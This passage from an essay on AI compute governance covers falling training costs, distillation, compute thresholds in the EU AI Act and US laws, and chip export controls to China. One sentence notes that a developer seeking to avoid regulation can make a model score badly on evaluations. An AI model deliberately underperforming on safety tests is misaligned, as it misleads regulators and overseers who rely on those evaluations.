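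Among later models with published figures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, is one of the cheapest to come close to GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, training it took about as much compute as GPT-3, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That would cost about $500,000 at DeepSeek's cost per operation. OpenAI's documentation implies that training took a little over 200,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost just over $400,000 at $2 an hour. gpt-oss-20b scores about 85% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, when it reasons at length, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

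If that counts as a match, the compute needed fell nearly seventyfold in under two and a half years, or about sixfold a year. Even at the slower threefold rate, the cost of the final training run for a model of this standard would have fallen to $100,000 by about September 2026, more than three years earlier than under Heim's trend.

But an exam score is a narrow test, and a small model can store fewer facts than a large one. Part of the compute saved in training is also used later, when gpt-oss-20b works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. And the chip-hours don't include OpenAI's years of experience, its large research budget or the stronger models it could draw on.

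### Learning from stronger models

Heim mentioned a shortcut that the formula leaves out: distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than training it from scratch on raw text. Heim's example was Alpaca, which researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Epoch AI cites an earlier case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and needed about 3% of the compute.

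Cost figures for distilled models usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. This hardly matters to an outsider who wants a GPT-4-level model, because someone else has already paid for that training. Distillation is less useful at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, and Heim doubted that a student would surpass its teacher. It therefore lowers the cost of old capabilities much faster than the cost of new ones, and GPT-4's capabilities were very old by late 2026.

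### Secrecy and the supply of ideas

Heim expected secrecy to slow down imitators. The leading American companies have stayed secretive, but Meta and DeepSeek both described at length how they trained their open models. Those descriptions are probably enough for a developer aiming only at GPT-4's level, though the leading companies still keep secret whatever they have discovered since.

Heim also suspected that new ideas were getting harder to find, though more people were looking for them. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found no slowdown up to 2023, and if anything a slight acceleration. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence for Heim's suspicion. Barnett, also at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Excluding the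 nine that needed almost none, that compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. New ideas may now take more compute to find, or researchers may have had more chips to use.

Barnett mainly asked whether limiting researchers' compute would stop algorithms from improving. Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. These counts give minor adjustments the same weight as breakthroughs, but both limits would have allowed the transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

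The estimates cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests on bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers under a tight cap could easily overlook it. But researchers with less compute would also use it more carefully. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they would have more effect by 2028 if experiments keep growing.

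### Memory

Heim was right that chip memory grows more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory capacity and bandwidth on Nvidia's data-centre chips double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because chip prices have also risen, this suggests that memory per dollar doubles only about once a decade. In 2023, Heim put the memory of an AI chip at 40 to 80 gigabytes and the size of a large model at half a terabyte to a terabyte, so even storing such a model took many chips. DeepSeek-V3 has the same problem, since all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory although only a small fraction are active at a time.

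So far, people have dealt with the shortage by making smaller models. A model the size of gpt-oss-20b can run on a good home computer, though training it takes several times more memory than running it. Renting chips also helps, because a thousand chips for an hour cost about the same as one chip for a thousand hours. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 500 H100s. The same work would take nearly six years on a single H100 at home.

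## Thresholds and export controls in practice

In a 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Heim suggested that a regulator choose a compute threshold, work out roughly how many chips a developer needs to cross it, and check on anyone who wants that many. For example, the regulator would check on a developer who wanted 5,000 chips for six months, but not one renting 500.

Heim didn't say which chips, but the figure fits Nvidia's A100. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Heim wrote with Leonie Koessler in 2024, gives the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second. Real training runs get much less than that, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of their rated speed over six months (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds), the total is

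$$5{,}000 \times (312 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times (1.58 \times 10^{7}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. OpenAI used more chips for less time. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips at roughly 25,000. If they were A100s running at the same 40% utilization, training would have taken about 11 weeks.

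A threshold expressed in chips goes out of date quickly. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second and its B200 at about 2,250 trillion, so 1,600 H100s or 700 B200s can do the work of Heim's 5,000 chips. Someone with 5,000 B200s could finish the training run in under four weeks. Heim also wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, which would now miss many owners who could train a model of this size.

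Cloud providers would do most of the monitoring. They bill by the chip and the hour, so they know the maximum compute a customer could have used for training, but not whether the customer trained one big model or ten small ones, or only ran a finished model. For projects above the threshold, Heim imagined one licence for the developer before training, when there is no model to inspect, and another for the finished model before release. He expected the developer licence to be harder to win support for, because most people worry more about the use of a dangerous model than its existence.

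### How a fixed threshold ages

Counting operations instead of chips solves only part of the problem, because better algorithms keep bringing old capabilities below any fixed number. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold a year from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it drops below a threshold *F* after

$$\frac{\ln(2.1 \times 10^{25}/F)}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}$$

At this rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by around November 2023, eight months after its release and before the EU had adopted that figure as its threshold. It would have taken less than 10²⁴ FLOP by around the end of 2025, 2.8 years after release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP a few months sooner, at least if exam questions are a fair test. This fall in required compute matters mainly for rules aimed at a fixed level of ability.

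Cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring more developers above the threshold. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years and rental prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2031. University groups and small companies could then be subject to rules written for companies like OpenAI.

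It isn't obvious whether a regulator should respond by raising or lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers the same capabilities, but also a reason to raise it, since a low threshold covers many small developers and places a heavy burden on them and the regulator. Cheaper chips are only a reason to raise it. They let more people afford a training run of a given size without making the resulting model more capable, so a regulator who raises the threshold because of them reduces its workload but accepts more risk. The EU AI Act lists hardware efficiency among the reasons for updating its threshold, which Heim and Koessler suspect reflects a misunderstanding.

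A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would now be just under 10²⁶. Such a rule would keep up with the frontier but would stop covering any capability that developers could reach with less compute than the new threshold.

### Thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, which was the closest anyone came to Heim's registry. But that rule covered only clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations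 per second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100s.

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article Heim co-wrote. No model known to exceed 10²⁶ had come out by then.

The EU AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

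In the US, states have continued to pursue compute thresholds. California's governor vetoed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

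Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so the decision to block a model would ultimately depend on its behaviour in tests, however officials choose which models to test.

The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ greatly affects how many models a law covers. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to be above 10²⁵, Inflection-2, and several that outsiders estimated to be above it, including GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027,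 its more cautious scenario gives 10 and its more aggressive one gives 80. The projections exclude non-notable models and count all variants built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator might have to deal with more.

The figure for 2027 may still be too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, leading developers are crossing that threshold less often than their spending would suggest, and a law that considered each model separately and started at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of one leading company's new models.

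These counts aren't directly comparable with Heim's 2023 guess that fewer than 30 "actors" would need watching, which was about organisations ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, at a cost of a few million dollars. A thousand A100s could do about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in two months, far below either threshold. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Many developers train several models, but it seems doubtful that the number of organisations working at the scale Heim described was still under 30.

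### What a count of training compute misses

Heim and Koessler would use training compute thresholds only to pick out models for closer examination, and would leave most decisions about safety measures to evaluations and risk assessments. They called training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. More compute reduces a model's errors, fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and greater capability often means more danger, but none of these relationships is exact.

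They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. This was reasonable in 2024, when fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the compute. Developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring every version would be a burden.

That advice is less sound now because of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%.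 o1 also spent longer on each answer, but its reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, so a count that gives every operation equal weight would barely increase.

According to the same article, compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in four to seven months. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because it soon reaches the limit on total compute. Even so, a regulator who counted only pretraining today could be ignoring a large share of training compute.

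Counting all the compute that goes into a model is also difficult. The EU's total includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another. Biden's order did not count synthetic data. When a small model is distilled from a large one, the rules usually count only the small model's training run. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a covered model, if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Existing rules also leave out the compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

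Training thresholds don't count compute used after training. A user can let a model reason for longer or give it tools such as a web browser, and it will then manage tasks it would otherwise fail. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that rapid growth in this kind of use would "derail" governance by training thresholds. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says only that it might undermine these measures. The milder claim seems right, because extra inference costs money every time and requires chips, so other controls on compute could still apply to someone who relies on it.

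Defenders of thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse as a first test. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a cloud provider can check the figure afterwards without seeing how the model works. Evaluations can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation can make the model score badly. Epoch AI's article also accepts that the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing where developers spend the most compute.

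This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test those, and reinforcement learning and distillation both increase the number of such models. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials find out about them in time.

### Reporting how companies use compute

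Governments could also use compute without setting a threshold. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down. Once the reports are reliable, a company could commit to using no more than, say, 10% of its compute for AI research.

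A limit of this kind covers experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. It would also slow the search for those algorithms. Lifland worries that if governments only delay large training runs, improved methods will accumulate unused and cause a sudden jump when the runs resume.

The auditors would have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. In 2023 Heim considered much of this an open research problem. A developer might be able to prove cryptographically that it had trained a particular model, but it would also have to prove that its remaining chips were not training another model. Heim and colleagues note that internet traffic offers some physical evidence, because chips serving customers need it constantly, while training usually draws on data stored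 on site. But a company could disguise research as customer use, a possibility Lifland says auditors would have to rule out.

### Chip exports to China

In October 2022, before Heim spoke to Wiblin, the US restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Heim was fairly sure that restricting the equipment was wise. He thought the chip controls were more debatable, but good on balance.

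The export controls covered chips that were fast and could exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced that rate to 400 for the Chinese market but left the chips' computing speed unchanged. Heim thought this made training a leading model only about 10% less efficient, or 30% "if you're really lucky". He wanted a penalty of tenfold or more.

Later evidence supports a low figure. In January 2025, Heim and Huang wrote in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that the H800, one of the modified chips, performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. They give no percentage, so their comparison doesn't show whether the figure is 10% or 30%. The US closed this gap in the controls in October 2023, which Heim and Huang treat as the start of the real restrictions.

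Heim also said that the controls would become more effective over time. The speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, a country that can buy only the chips of a certain year will need about four times as many chips as its rivals to match them after three years, and 11 times as many after five. But the 2022 rule didn't limit China to the chips of a certain year, because Nvidia could keep selling it faster ones as long as the connections between them stayed slow. Heim therefore doubted that Chinese training runs would fall steadily further behind under the rules of the time, so his prediction depended on the US tightening them.

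Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened the rules. After October 2023, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip that is poor for training models but good for running them (inference). Heim and Huang wanted the US to address these sales because reasoning models had made inference more important. They estimated that AI companies already used 60% to 80% of their compute for inference, and argued that a chip shortage hurts a whole industry more than it hurts any single training run. DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 chips to train V3, but serving many users or generating data to train the next model takes many more.

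In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Under the rules that followed in January, officials decide on licences case by case, and sales to China can't exceed half the equivalent US volume (*The economics of compute export controls*). *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the US should protect its lead in total compute instead of trying to keep China's chips a generation behind. Heim made a similar point in 2023, when he said the worry was supercomputers rather than individual chips.

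China's shortage of hardware is now severe. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The gap fits Heim's prediction, though a comparison of two sites can't show how much of it export controls caused. Colossus 2 is also far larger than most data centres in countries that face no controls.

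Chinese models have not fallen nearly as far behind. The best open-weight one is about three months behind the best public closed models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be more efficient. Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek had learned to be efficient by experimenting on many chips, including a cluster of 10,000 A100s and a reported 50,000 H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money.

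Chinese developers could also rent chips in data centres abroad. Heim had seen renting as an advantage for governments, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip is much harder to control. By that reasoning, the US should have been readier to rent chips to China than to sell them. In early 2026, however, it was reopening sales of the H200 while Congress considered restricting remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this combination as sending mixed signals.

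A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres. If that forecast is right, rented chips have been offsetting much of the controls' effect, and Chinese models should start to fall further behind during 2027.
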